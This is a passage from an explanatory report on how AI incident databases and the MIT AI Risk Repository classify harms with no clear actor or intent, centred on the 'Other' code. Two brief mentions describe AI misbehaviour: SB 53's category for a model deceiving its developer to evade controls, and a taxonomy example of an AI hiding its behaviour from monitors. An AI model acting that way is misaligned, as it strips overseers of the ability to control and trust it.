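# Coding AI harms that have no identifiable actor and no clear intent

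## Records, codes and the "Other" category

Harms from artificial intelligence are documented in two kinds of public collection. AI incident databases record events, such as a driverless car hitting a cyclist or a chatbot giving a teenager dangerous advice, and AI risk repositories collect warnings about harms that could happen. Researchers and regulators use both to find out which problems recur and where a rule or a better design might prevent them, so they sort the entries by cause. The categories often depend on who caused the harm and whether that person or system meant to. Courts ask similar questions when an injured person seeks compensation.

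Many entries fit easily into a specific category. Those placed under a heading such as "Other", "unclear" or "unknown" are harder to interpret, because some may describe harms that nobody in particular caused and others may only reflect a newspaper article that left out a detail.

### Incident records and risk records

An incident record is a database entry for an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, according to a public account. Researchers often use three collections of these records.

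Human editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID) attach news articles, court filings and other public documents to a numbered incident, so ten articles about one crash make one record. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) instruct the editors to record public allegations without ruling on every factual claim, and to write "allegedly" or "reportedly" where the facts are disputed.

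The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the largely automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A news service groups articles about the same event. Language models then label each group an incident if harm occurred, a hazard if harm could plausibly have followed, or unrelated. The OECD acknowledges in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that the monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents and hazards worldwide.

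The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a wider scope. According to its OECD catalogue entry, *AIAAIC Repository*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and now includes public controversies as well as harmful events. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used 1,478 of its entries, along with 1,200 from the AIID and 7,027 from the OECD monitor.

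Even the number of incidents depends on who counts them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reported 9,218 incidents in the OECD monitor alone. Some months later, in *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined all three collections and counted 9,001 incidents, 6,129 of them from the OECD monitor. They had discarded news clusters in which no harm occurred or AI was not involved, and merged records of the same event.

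A risk record, by contrast, describes a possible harm in the words of a published document, and the harm need not have happened. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) introduced a collection of such records, the MIT AI Risk Repository, in *The AI Risk Repository*. By the March 2026 version, they had extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and lists. They define an AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. For the AIID, Atherton and McGregor instead tell editors that a general risk or trend does not count as an incident without a specific event.

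Percentages of incident records are shares of reported events, while percentages of risk records are shares of passages in documents, so one can change without the other. Suppose fifty frameworks each include a warning about an arms race between states over military AI, while ten frameworks mention fraud with cloned voices. The repository gains fifty records about arms races and ten about fraud. An incident database may hold hundreds of records of voice fraud and none of an arms race, because no reporter can identify the day the arms race caused harm. If coders file every arms-race warning under "Other", that category grows in the repository but does not change in the database.

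Neither percentage measures how often AI causes harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) shows why. It catalogues 487 disclosures about AI agents, systems that act through software tools on someone's behalf. Real harm occurred in 184 of them, or 38%. These included 179 of the 202 attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, but only 5 of the 285 security disclosures and research demonstrations. Adding another hundred laboratory demonstrations that caused no harm would lower the overall figure to 31% without making the agents in daily use any safer.

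The two kinds of percentage are easy to confuse because the same labels appear on both kinds of record. The MIT team devised its entity, intent and timing codes for risks, but the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* now includes them among the schemes that outside groups have applied to incidents. A bare statement that some share of "AI harms" has the entity code "Other" could therefore refer to events or to warnings. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the mismatch between forward-looking risk categories and records of actual incidents among the field's unsolved problems.

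### Coding, and why lists need a leftover value

Coding means assigning a record one of a fixed set of values in a field. The MIT repository's Causal Taxonomy, for example, has three fields, and each record gets exactly one value in each. Under entity, coders choose "Human", "AI" or "Other". Under intent, they choose "Intentional" for an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, "Unintentional" for an unexpected one, or "Other". Under timing, they choose whether the risk arises before or after the AI system is deployed, or "Other". The coders work from what the document presents and try not to read an intent into it, so a code reflects the document's account of a risk at least as much as the risk itself.

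The UN Statistics Division (2022) requires the categories in lists of this kind to be mutually exclusive, so that no item belongs in two of them, and jointly exhaustive, so that every item belongs somewhere. A United Nations glossary describes this as allocation "without duplication or omission". Each record then counts once, and the percentages add up to 100.

"Human" and "AI" cannot meet both requirements on their own. Some harms involve both, some seem to involve neither as a deciding cause, and some documents do not include this information. To cover every case with a longer list, the designers would have to foresee them all, and the list would still become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI techniques from before the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

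Coders therefore use a residual category when no named value fits. The residual share is the percentage of coded records in that category. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, observed that designers put such categories almost anywhere people must choose between options, from opinion surveys to library systems, and that things become residual for many different reasons. Ticking "none of the above" on a survey means something quite different from skipping the question.

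Some data standards keep those responses apart. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's (AIHW) *Business rules for METEOR* (2025) provides for supplementary values that capture missing information, alongside a field's ordinary values. For missing developer and deployer names in the AIID, by contrast, Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to enter "Unknown". If the source supports a role, such as "scammers", the editor enters the role. If even the role is uncertain, the editor leaves the field without a named entity. Atherton and McGregor also rank uninformative "Unknown" tags in older records as a high priority for removal. Removing them would lower any measure of uncertainty based on counting those tags, even though the underlying sources would be just as vague.

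### One clear actor, or many contributors

An invented case will serve for the rest. A patient dies because an ambulance arrives twenty minutes late.

Suppose a man with a grudge used a voice-cloning program to imitate the dispatcher and sent the crew to the wrong village. Many things had to go right for his plan to work, but his decision explains the death, and he meant to delay the ambulance. A coder can enter "Human" and "Intentional" without difficulty.

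Suppose instead that the ambulance sat in traffic on a street that used to be quiet. Three companies run navigation apps, and each app has begun to send drivers down that street because the route saves a minute or two. None of the companies knows what the others recommend, and each driver takes a sensible route. The street would still have filled if any one app had sent its users elsewhere or any one driver had taken another route, but without all that traffic the patient would have lived. This is diffuse causation, in which many contributions together produce the harm and none of them explains it alone.

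Diffuse causation concerns the causes of a harm, and a harm with many victims can still have a single cause. Allmendinger and colleagues describe how changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish media outlets by 60 to 80%, threatening their revenue and press freedom. They treat such harms as falling on society at large, so no single victim can hold the company to account. They could still name the company, however. The ambulance story is the reverse case, with one victim and thousands of contributors.

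Diffuse causation does not always lead to a residual code. If a hundred companies each take a small shortcut and a disaster follows, a coder may enter "Human" because every contributor was human. The entity field records the type of actor, but not how many there were or whether any one of them made a difference. The share of cases given a residual code can therefore miss diffuse harms and include unrelated cases.

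### Three reasons for the same code

Three versions of the ambulance story would each receive the entity code "Other".

In one version the only source is a short newspaper item. It reports that the ambulance went to the wrong address after "a problem with the dispatch system", and that the ambulance service declined to comment. Perhaps an operator mistyped the street name, or speech-recognition software transcribed it wrongly. There is a definite answer, and an inquiry might find it, but the coder has only the article, so the actor is *unstated*. Records like this will always exist. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and found that uncertainty in incident reporting, including uncertainty about cause, is unavoidable.

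In another version, an inquiry has settled the facts. Triage software ranked the call as low priority, although the caller had described a heart attack. The dispatcher accepted the ranking without reading the caller's words, which were on the screen. Either a correct ranking or an attentive dispatcher would have saved the patient. The actor is *mixed*. The coder knows who acted but cannot choose between "Human" and "AI", because both apply and the field accepts only one value.

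In the remaining version, a traffic jam delays the ambulance. Here too the inquiry is complete. It has the routing records of all three apps and the position of every car, and it finds no decision whose reversal would have brought the ambulance in on time. The actor is *absent*, meaning that people and software made many decisions but none of them explains the harm, even with full information. In the mixed record, by contrast, changing either of two identifiable decisions would have saved the patient.

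The label "absent" is the most open to dispute of the three. A critic could argue that the town council chose not to close the street to through traffic, or that the companies chose not to share data with one another, and that the inquiry ended too soon. Sometimes the critic will be right and the actor will have been unstated rather than absent, but a coder working from a single news article can seldom tell.

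The overlap arises because the field has three codes for nine possible combinations. An account can identify a human decision as a cause, rule one out, or leave the question open, and the same three options apply to an AI decision.

| | An AI decision stands out as a cause | No AI decision does | No information about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A human decision stands out as a cause** | Other (mixed) | Human | Human |
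| **No human decision does** | AI | Other (absent) | Other (unstated) |
| **No information about humans** | AI | Other (unstated) | Other (unstated) |

"Other" covers five of the nine cells. Because some cells are more common than others, the table can't be used to predict what share of records will be coded "Other", but it shows how many kinds of case that one code has to cover.

The MIT team describes "Other" differently in three places. In their main table, Slattery and colleagues reserve it for risks that arise from the interaction of humans and AI, or whose cause the document leaves ambiguous or unspecified. In their supplement, they include cases where the main cause is neither a human nor an AI. The public website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, has the shorter "Due to some other reason or ambiguous". One real example in the supplement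 is a sentence warning that the software tools used to build language models are complex and could endanger the finished model. The coders chose "Other" because either a human or an AI might exploit those tools, but a reader who saw only that code could not tell why they chose it.

The intent field helps a little to distinguish these cases. The newspaper item is a double residual, meaning that it is coded "Other" for both entity and intent. The triage case is "Unintentional", because neither the software's error nor the dispatcher's lapse was expected. But if managers had cut the night shift knowing that some callers would wait longer, the delay would have been partly expected and partly unexpected, and the triage case would be a double residual too. Coders could reasonably disagree about the traffic jam. Every driver was pursuing a goal and none expected the jam, which suggests "Unintentional",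 but the definition requires an entity whose goal it was, and the record doesn't identify one.

Whether the share of records coded "Other" counts against frameworks based on actor and intent therefore depends on the kinds of cases it contains. If nearly all of them involve an actor the report didn't state, better reporting would empty the category and the frameworks could stay as they are. Cases with mixed actors would require a field that accepts more than one value. Cases with no actor are the hardest, because further investigation would not change how they are coded, and the patient's family would never receive compensation under a liability rule that requires a culprit.

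## Which harms enter an incident database

Coders see only the harms that have been recorded, and the death in the traffic jam might never be. The family knows that the ambulance came late, but for the death to be recorded as an AI incident, someone would have to suspect the navigation apps, obtain their routing data and publish an account. A database editor would then have to agree that the traffic jam involved AI.

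*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes six filters that a harm must pass to enter a database. People have to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and make a record that survives. The record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. Losses compound across the filters, so a moderate disadvantage at each one can exclude nearly all cases of a particular kind. In a hypothetical example, if 80% of cases passed each filter, 26% would pass all six; if only 50% passed each one, fewer than 2% would.

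A fatal driverless-car crash under investigation by a regulator is very likely to enter an incident database. Slow and diffuse harms are among the least likely to be recorded. The framework's example is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No victim can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

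### What counts as an incident

McGregor (2026) recalls in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that in 2018 the people building what became the AI Incident Database (AIID) had a spreadsheet of cases but no name for them. They rejected "accidents" and "failures" because those words leave out intended harms, and "hazards" and "threats" because they were "not event-y". They chose "incidents", a word that fits a single event, such as a crash, better than it fits a trend.

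Other organisations use the word but don't agree on its meaning. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025. The table compares three definitions from databases with two from laws, mostly using wording that Sidhu and colleagues collected.

| Definition | What kind of occurrence? | Must harm have happened? | Could a gradual harm with many contributors qualify? |
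|---|---|---|---|
| AIID: incident | An event in which AI played an important part | No, a near miss is enough | Only if editors can identify a specific event or traceable episode |
| OECD: incident | An event, circumstance or series of events | Yes | Yes |
| AIAAIC: incident | A sudden event that becomes public | No, potential harm is enough | Not if "sudden" has its usual meaning |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | An incident or malfunction of an AI system | Yes | Rarely |
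| California's SB 53: critical safety incident | One of four listed events involving a frontier model | In three of the four | Hardly ever |

The OECD's definition is the most open to gradual harm, because a "circumstance" need not happen on a particular day and AI may lead to the harm "directly or indirectly". A driverless car that hits a cyclist does direct harm. If a manager reads about the productivity of chatbots and leaves two junior posts vacant, and a graduate stays unemployed as a result, AI has contributed only through the manager's choice. The definition covers both cases, with no limit on the number of steps between the AI system and the harm and no minimum for AI's contribution.

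The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, also uses the words "directly or indirectly", but its list of harms is shorter than the OECD's and omits harm to "communities". A serious incident under the Act must lead to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 sets a reporting deadline of two days for infrastructure disruption, ten days for a death and fifteen days for the rest.

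A gradual harm could still meet this definition if it came from one system. Recruitment software that rejected women over several years might breach equality law, and its provider would be easy to identify. But with a general fall in hiring, no single company would know that it had something to report, or when the reporting deadline began.

SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, to report four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers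 must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York has adopted the same definition of a reportable incident. A slow change in the labour market fits none of the four categories.

Reports under these laws may never reach the public databases. *A pragmatic classification framework* points out that EU authorities have no mandate to publish the reports they receive, and that the California and New York laws do not require public disclosure.

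For the AI Incident Database (AIID), Atherton and McGregor ask editors whether the harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the AI system. AI need not be the only cause or even the main one. One group of annotators applied a stricter definition to the database, requiring a direct link to the system's behaviour. Atherton and McGregor's test works well for the cloned dispatcher's voice, since the crew would have gone to the right village without it. The test gives an odd result for the traffic jam, because removing any one navigation app would probably not have prevented the jam, but removing all three probably would have. An editor could treat the three apps as one "sociotechnical arrangement", which is how the guide defines an AI system, but three unconnected companies ran them.

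### Hazards, issues and the edges of an event

The OECD and the AI Incident Database (AIID) each have a category for reports that fall short of an incident. The OECD's category is hazards, and the AIID's is "issues", which are alleged harms that have yet to occur "or be detected". The AIID gives an article about deepfakes and internet relationships as an example of a report that did not qualify as an incident, explaining, "We lack a specific example."

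The OECD and AIID differ most in how they classify a harm that has already happened but shows up only in statistics. Under the OECD's definition, it can be an incident. Atherton and McGregor tell AIID editors to classify a study that finds such a harm as an issue until someone can identify the events behind it, which puts it in the same category as harms that have not happened.

AIID editors have indexed some harms to society as incidents even when no individual had clearly suffered, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. One of these incidents still involved a named company and system. YouTube's recommendations reportedly showed election-fraud content disproportionately to people who already doubted the election result.

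Even an undisputed incident can have unclear boundaries. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. *Lessons for Editors* reports that nobody can say precisely when the faulty components came into use, and that the harm has no obvious end, since many children went into foster care. The editors also had to choose between recording one incident for the whole scandal and one for each family. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to decide when an incident begins and ends, and how a database should count one model's harm to many people.

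Whether coders record the scandal as one incident or many affects any percentage that researchers calculate later. It could add one record or thousands to the "Other" category. Atherton and McGregor offer some defaults. Editors date an incident by the event itself, or by the first known harm if it is ongoing, and use an article's publication date only as a last resort. They can record a coordinated campaign as one incident and still give a separate record to an episode within it that has its own victim or date. These rules work for a disinformation campaign, which has an operator and an aim, but help less with a trend that nobody is running.

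### How the databases collect the news

The AIID depends on people who send in articles. *A pragmatic classification framework* counted 1,460 incidents in the database around May 2026, up from the 869 that *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) reported for January 2025. A group of 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of the submissions, and most of them said they submit articles they happen to come across. Atherton and McGregor warn that wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting are probably overrepresented, while harms that unfold as "ordinary administration" may be underrepresented.

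The OECD monitor is much broader. According to the OECD, the news service it uses, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them, and about 1,000 of the groups concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger model checks the rest. Models then label each article separately, and each group gets the most common label among its articles. Around May 2026, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

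To avoid duplicates, the software compares each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones and uses a language model to determine whether they belong together. But the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. A crash gets most of its coverage in the first few days, whereas a trend can make news again whenever someone publishes a new figure.

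Both databases also contain composite stories, which describe a pattern rather than a single case. *A pragmatic classification framework* searched for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users. In the AIID it found two matching incidents for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two composite stories accounted for nearly all of the increase.

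The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed composite stories and duplicates. A single AIID record, by contrast, can cover thousands of harms.

### The jobs that young workers did not get

Young people's difficulty in finding a first job is a good test of these rules, because the evidence is unusually detailed but does not identify an event. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, an update of their study first released in August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked employment by age across five groups of occupations, sorted by how easily language models could take over their tasks. They used records from ADP, a payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time US employees a month at firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026.

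From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the study found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

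The 2025 version's best-known figure, 13%, came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at individual firms. On the simpler measure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer, the gap was already 15% in July 2025. It has therefore grown by four percentage points in about a year, not by the six-point difference between the two headline figures.

How much of this is due to AI remains uncertain. In a longer-running sample of firms, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with a college degree halved the difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Education could explain the difference instead of AI, or it could be how AI has its effect, since language models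 are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and national surveys show a weaker pattern than the ADP data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes similar uncertainty in separate work by Tucker, who found that early-career hiring in exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, though after adjustment some of those trends may have started earlier.

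Two findings also suggest that AI could be a cause. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and the declines occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help them do the work. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that the pattern is "not going away," but he and his colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal.

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that AI caused the entire gap. There would still be no event to record. The gap comes from reduced hiring, and young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them at a higher rate than before. A layoff has a date, an employer and a person who lost a job. A vacancy that a company never advertised leaves no such trace, and a graduate who fails to find work cannot know which missing vacancy would have been theirs. (Brynjolfsson and colleagues do cite suggestive evidence from California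 of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers, and those cases would be easier to document.)

There is also no single actor. Thousands of employers may each have left a post or two unfilled. AI companies sold them the tools, and senior staff began to use chatbots for work they once gave to juniors. If any one employer had hired as before, the 19% would hardly have changed. This is diffuse causation on a national scale, whether or not a court would compensate anyone for it.

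An AIID editor following the current guide would file the study as an issue, because it does not identify a specific event. If a company announced that it had replaced its graduate intake with AI, the editor could record an incident and name the company as the deployer. The database would then contain only the small part of the harm that had a clear actor.

The OECD monitor has the opposite problem of recording a single trend many times. It contains at least nine entries on young or entry-level workers from May 2025 to August 2026, and they overlap, although some cover different countries. The first was *AI-driven automation slashes entry-level tech jobs by over 50%* (2025), followed by *AI Automation Shrinks Entry-Level Job Market for US College Graduates* (2025) in July and *AI Reduces Job Prospects for Stanford Software Graduates* (2025) in December. Two entries from 2026, *AI Adoption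 Leads to Job Losses Among Entry-Level Workers in the US* and *AI Adoption Causes Significant Job Losses for Entry-Level Workers Globally*, rest on research by Goldman Sachs.

The payroll study became an entry, *Stanford Study Finds AI Displaces Young Workers in Entry-Level Jobs* (2025). The entry's machine-written explanation describes the fall in employment as "a realized harm caused by the use of AI systems", a stronger claim than the researchers make. An entry on South Korea, *AI Adoption Leads to Significant Job Losses Among Young Workers in South Korea* (2026), attributes the losses to both AI and a manufacturing downturn.

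The language models did not apply the definition consistently either. In October 2025, five outlets ran a story under the same headline, and the monitor grouped the copies as *AI Adoption Reduces Entry-Level Job Opportunities for Young Workers* (2025). The models labelled four copies as incidents and the fifth as a hazard, and the monitor used the majority label. One of the four was labelled an incident even though the accompanying explanation described the article as covering a "broad, systemic impact" and no discrete event. In *Generative AI Drives Job Losses Among Young Tech Workers* (2025), a model labelled one article as background information because it lacked a concrete event.

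### How selection changes the residual share

Uneven recording can distort later percentages. Suppose AI causes 1,000 separate harms, and in 200 of them no one's decision explains the outcome. If a database records 10% of the other 800 but only 1% of these 200, it will hold 80 records with a responsible actor and 2 without. Even if coders put both of those under "Other", that category will make up only 2.4% of the records, although harms without a responsible actor are 20% of the total.

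If the database enters each of those two harms nine times as trend stories keep appearing, it will have 18 such records out of 98, or 18%. That share is almost right only because one error nearly cancels out the other. A low residual share in an incident database is therefore weak evidence that diffuse harms are rare, and a rising share may reflect only repeated coverage.

Selection also affects which kinds of cases end up under "Other". A vague newspaper item about a crash can still become a record, because the crash is an event even if the reporter did not find out who caused it. A harm with no responsible actor is less likely to become a record at all. The "Other" records will therefore probably overrepresent harms whose actor was not reported, relative to harms that had no responsible actor.

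The gap between the risks researchers warn about and the incidents databases contain is consistent with this account but does not prove it. Rao and colleagues found that the risks researchers emphasize, such as governance failures, effects on society and threats to human agency, account for fewer than 15% of AIID incidents. Researchers may exaggerate these risks, or the harms may be real but seldom occur as distinct events.

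## How often AI risks are coded "Other" in the MIT repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository records risks from published lists, whether or not they have appeared in the news. If a list includes the risk that people will slowly lose control over their own lives, the repository records it just as it records fraud. Harms with no responsible actor should therefore be easier to find in the repository than in an incident database.

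Slattery and colleagues include only English-language documents in the repository that classify AI risks across sectors and places, and they exclude documents about a single kind of risk. For example, they would exclude a paper entirely about AI and youth unemployment but include a line about unemployment in a general list of AI risks. The percentages below are shares of the risks these documents warn about, not of events that have happened.

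### From eight paths to three fields

The Causal Taxonomy is based on a grid in Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The grid has two rows, for AI that becomes dangerous before deployment and AI that becomes dangerous afterwards. Its four columns are causes: people acting on purpose, people making a mistake, the system's environment, and the system itself, for example when it improves its own abilities. Each of the eight combinations is called a "path". For example, using a language model to write fake news for political gain belongs to Path B, which covers deliberate human action after deployment. Slattery and colleagues chose the grid because it was simple, comprehensive, and among the five most-cited frameworks they had found.

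The environment column could include dangers that neither a person nor an AI system had chosen, and the MIT team kept this category in the first stage of its work. To code individual risks, the team split Yampolskiy's causes into two fields. The first recorded whether the cause was inside the AI system, outside it, both or unclear. The second recorded intent as "Intentional", "Unintentional", "Both", "Environmental" or "Unclear". "Environmental" meant that a risk occurred "due to the environment, without an intentional actor". The team gave the example that AI might have unexpected negative effects because of complexity.

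Three members of the team then tried these codes on a set of risks. They found "cause" too broad and replaced it with "actor". They noticed that they had used "Environmental" only to show that a risk had no actor, so they moved it from the intent field to the actor field. They also wanted "Other" as well as "Ambiguous", because one document had mentioned aliens, which are clearly neither human nor AI.

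After a second trial, the team merged nearly all of these distinctions. Most clearly worded risks had fit one of two values in each field, so the team kept those two and put everything else under "Other". The last name change, from "actor" to "entity", was made after an expert reviewer argued that "actor" confused AI agents with tools. The reviewer gave the example of a gun, which people use to kill but which is not an actor.

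The table follows the three kinds of residual case through these changes.

| Kind of case | First draft | After the first trial | Final taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mixed:** several values apply | "Both" | No separate code for actors | "Other" |
| **Unstated:** the source does not say | "Unclear" | "Ambiguous" | "Other" |
| **Absent:** nobody's decision explains the harm | "Environmental", under intent | "Environmental", under actor | "Other" |

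A scheme with three values per field is quicker to use and easier to explain, but the published codes don't show which "Other" risks would once have been coded "Environmental". To count them, someone would have to reread every risk coded "Other".

### How a sentence gets its code

Coders follow the wording of the source document, so small differences in grammar can change a code. Suppose three lists include the risk of biased lending software at the same bank. A coder would mark "banks use biased software to assess loans" in the first list as "Human" and "the model rejects qualified applicants" in the second as "AI". The third list has only "bias in lending", which would be "Other" if the coder could use it at all.

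Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that a document warning about discrimination may be intended to hold developers responsible, but they code the risk as "AI" if the text has a phrase such as "the model generates". They also sort risks by topic into 24 subdomains. In the 2025 version of the repository, 64% of the risks in the subdomain on unfair discrimination are coded as both "AI" and "Unintentional".

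Coders enter "Other" when a risk fits more than one value of a causal factor. For topics, they instead put a risk that fits two subdomains into the more relevant one. If they also chose the more important cause, fewer risks would be coded "Other". Some risks would therefore be coded "Other" under the current rule even if every document were clear.

One person extracts each risk from its document and another codes it, discussing it with the team where necessary. Three people shared the coding.

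A risk is coded "Intentional" if the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal. Nobody has to want the harm, and the entity pursuing the goal can be an AI system, such as one that hides its behaviour from its monitors so it can keep pursuing an objective. Among the risks about dangerous AI capabilities, 67% are coded "AI" and "Intentional", and 2% are coded "Human" and "Intentional".

The definition does not specify whose expectation counts. A company that replaces its call centre with chatbots expects to cut jobs, so the job losses look intentional even if the company's goal was to save money. If many companies do the same and unemployment rises across the region, an economist may have expected the rise even if the managers did not.

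For the March 2026 article, Slattery and colleagues revised the definition of entity "Other", dropping "some other reason" and adding human-AI interaction. In June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website still had the definition from the 2024 and 2025 versions.

The new wording is clearer than the old about mixed causes but less clear about harms with no identifiable actor. It fits the ambulance call that software ranked too low and a dispatcher failed to check. It might even fit the traffic jam, since the drivers were following their apps. The old definition covered a hospital losing its diagnostic software because a storm damaged a data centre. The new wording does not clearly cover that case, since the cause is neither ambiguous nor an interaction between people and AI.

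The new definition probably changed few codes. About 94% of the coded risks in the 2026 article had already been coded by 2025, under the old definition, and the article's description of its method doesn't mention recoding. Slattery and colleagues also observe that existing frameworks "rarely theorized these interaction effects explicitly". If few codes changed, most risks coded "Other" must still be ones whose cause the source left ambiguous or unspecified, although the article gives no breakdown.

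### The share under "Other"

As of the March 2026 article, 21% of coded risks had the entity code "Other". The table compares the three published analyses. The 2026 figures for intent and timing, and the 2025 figure for timing, are 100% minus the total for the named values.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 43 | 65 | 74 |
| Risks extracted | 777 | 1,612 | 1,725 |
| Risks with causal codes | about 670 | 1,390 | 1,480 |
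| Entity: "Human" | 34% | 39% | 38% |
| Entity: "AI" | 51% | 41% | 42% |
| Entity: "Other" | 15% | 20% | 21% |
| Intent: "Other" | 27% | 31% | about 30% |
| Timing: "Other" | 24% | about 25% | about 25% |

Most of the increase in entity "Other" came between 2024 and 2025. About 100 risks had that code in the first version and about 280 in the next. If the older codes stayed the same, roughly a quarter of the newly coded risks were "Other", compared with 15% of the original ones. The definition did not change between those versions. Either the added documents were vaguer about causes or the coders had become more willing to use the category, but we cannot tell which from the percentages.

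The further rise to 21% is too small to interpret. It depends on 90 newly coded risks, and because the published percentages are rounded, anywhere from 20 to 46 of those could have been "Other".

The share of risks coded "AI" fell by more than the share coded "Other" rose. In 2024, half of the coded risks were attributed to AI systems. A year later, the shares for people and AI systems were almost equal. These shares depend heavily on which frameworks the team has added to the repository, so a change between versions does not show that experts have changed their minds.

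All these percentages also leave out risks the team could not code. Of the 1,725 risks in the 2026 article, 1,480 have causal codes. Another 136 lacked the information needed to assess entity, intent or timing. The team discarded 87 more because they did not meet its definition of a risk. One of these was a heading that read "governance - regulation", with no explanation of how regulation was a risk.

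Those three groups add up to 1,703, which leaves 22 risks unaccounted for. The article mentions, without a count, that some descriptions were too broad to code, such as "damage to political and economic institutions", and these are probably the missing 22. The 2025 counts added up exactly (1,390 coded, 135 lacking information and 87 discarded), so the gap seems to come from the 113 risks added since then.

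The 136 risks without enough information make more difference. If all of them counted as "Other", the "Other" share for entity would rise from 21% to about 28%. They are currently left out of the calculation, whereas risks whose cause is ambiguous or unspecified count as "Other". The two cases are hard to tell apart, and "bias in lending", from the lending example, could plausibly be either.

In December 2025, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced about 200 new risks and a total of "over 1,700 coded risks". The published analyses imply 113 new risks, and only 1,480 risks in total have causal codes. Dividing by the larger total would wrongly put the share of risks with their entity coded "Other" at 18% instead of 21%. The repository still listed that update as its latest version in August 2026.

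### Risks that are "Other" twice

When a risk is coded "Other" on both entity and intent, a reader learns almost nothing about its cause. The 2025 version of the article includes a cross-table of the two fields, but the 2026 version does not.

In that version, 20% of coded risks were "Other" on entity and 31% were "Other" on intent. If the two codes were unrelated, about 6% of risks would have been "Other" on both (0.20 × 0.31), but at least 11% were. Intent was "Other" for more than half of the risks whose entity was "Other" (11 of every 20), compared with about a quarter of those whose entity was "Human" or "AI" (20 of every 80).

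Some of this connection comes from the definitions. Intent depends on an entity's goal, so a coder who cannot identify the entity often cannot identify the goal either. Short descriptions also contribute, because a heading of two or three words is likely to leave out both the entity and the goal.

The connection is far from complete, however, because some risks with no clear entity still have a clear intent. Among the risks about disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, 16% have no clear entity but are coded "Intentional". The coder could evidently tell from the text that the harm was intended, but not whether a person or an AI system intended it. Among the risks about relying too much on AI, 16% have no clear entity but are coded "Unintentional". A coder can recognise that nobody expected people to trust a chatbot's medical advice so completely, even if it is unclear whether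 the user or the chatbot was the cause.

Roughly 35 to 40% of the coded risks are "Other" on at least one of the two fields. Adding the shares for each field, 20% and 31%, counts risks coded "Other" on both fields twice, so subtracting that 11% overlap gives 40%. The overlap is a minimum, so the true share could be somewhat lower. More than a third of the coded risks therefore have no definite code for who would cause the harm, whether they would expect it, or both.

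In 2025, 135 risks had no codes because they lacked information. Counting them as double residuals would raise the share of double residuals from 11% to about 19%.

### Where the double residuals gather

The next table shows some of the subdomains from the 2025 version. Slattery and colleagues give percentages for each one, and the number of risks is the total that reproduces those percentages and fits the subdomain's share of the database. For example, the percentages for all nine combinations of entity and intent under loss of human agency match a total of 38 risks, 12 of them double residuals.

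| Subdomain | Risks | Entity "Other" | Intent "Other" | Both "Other" |
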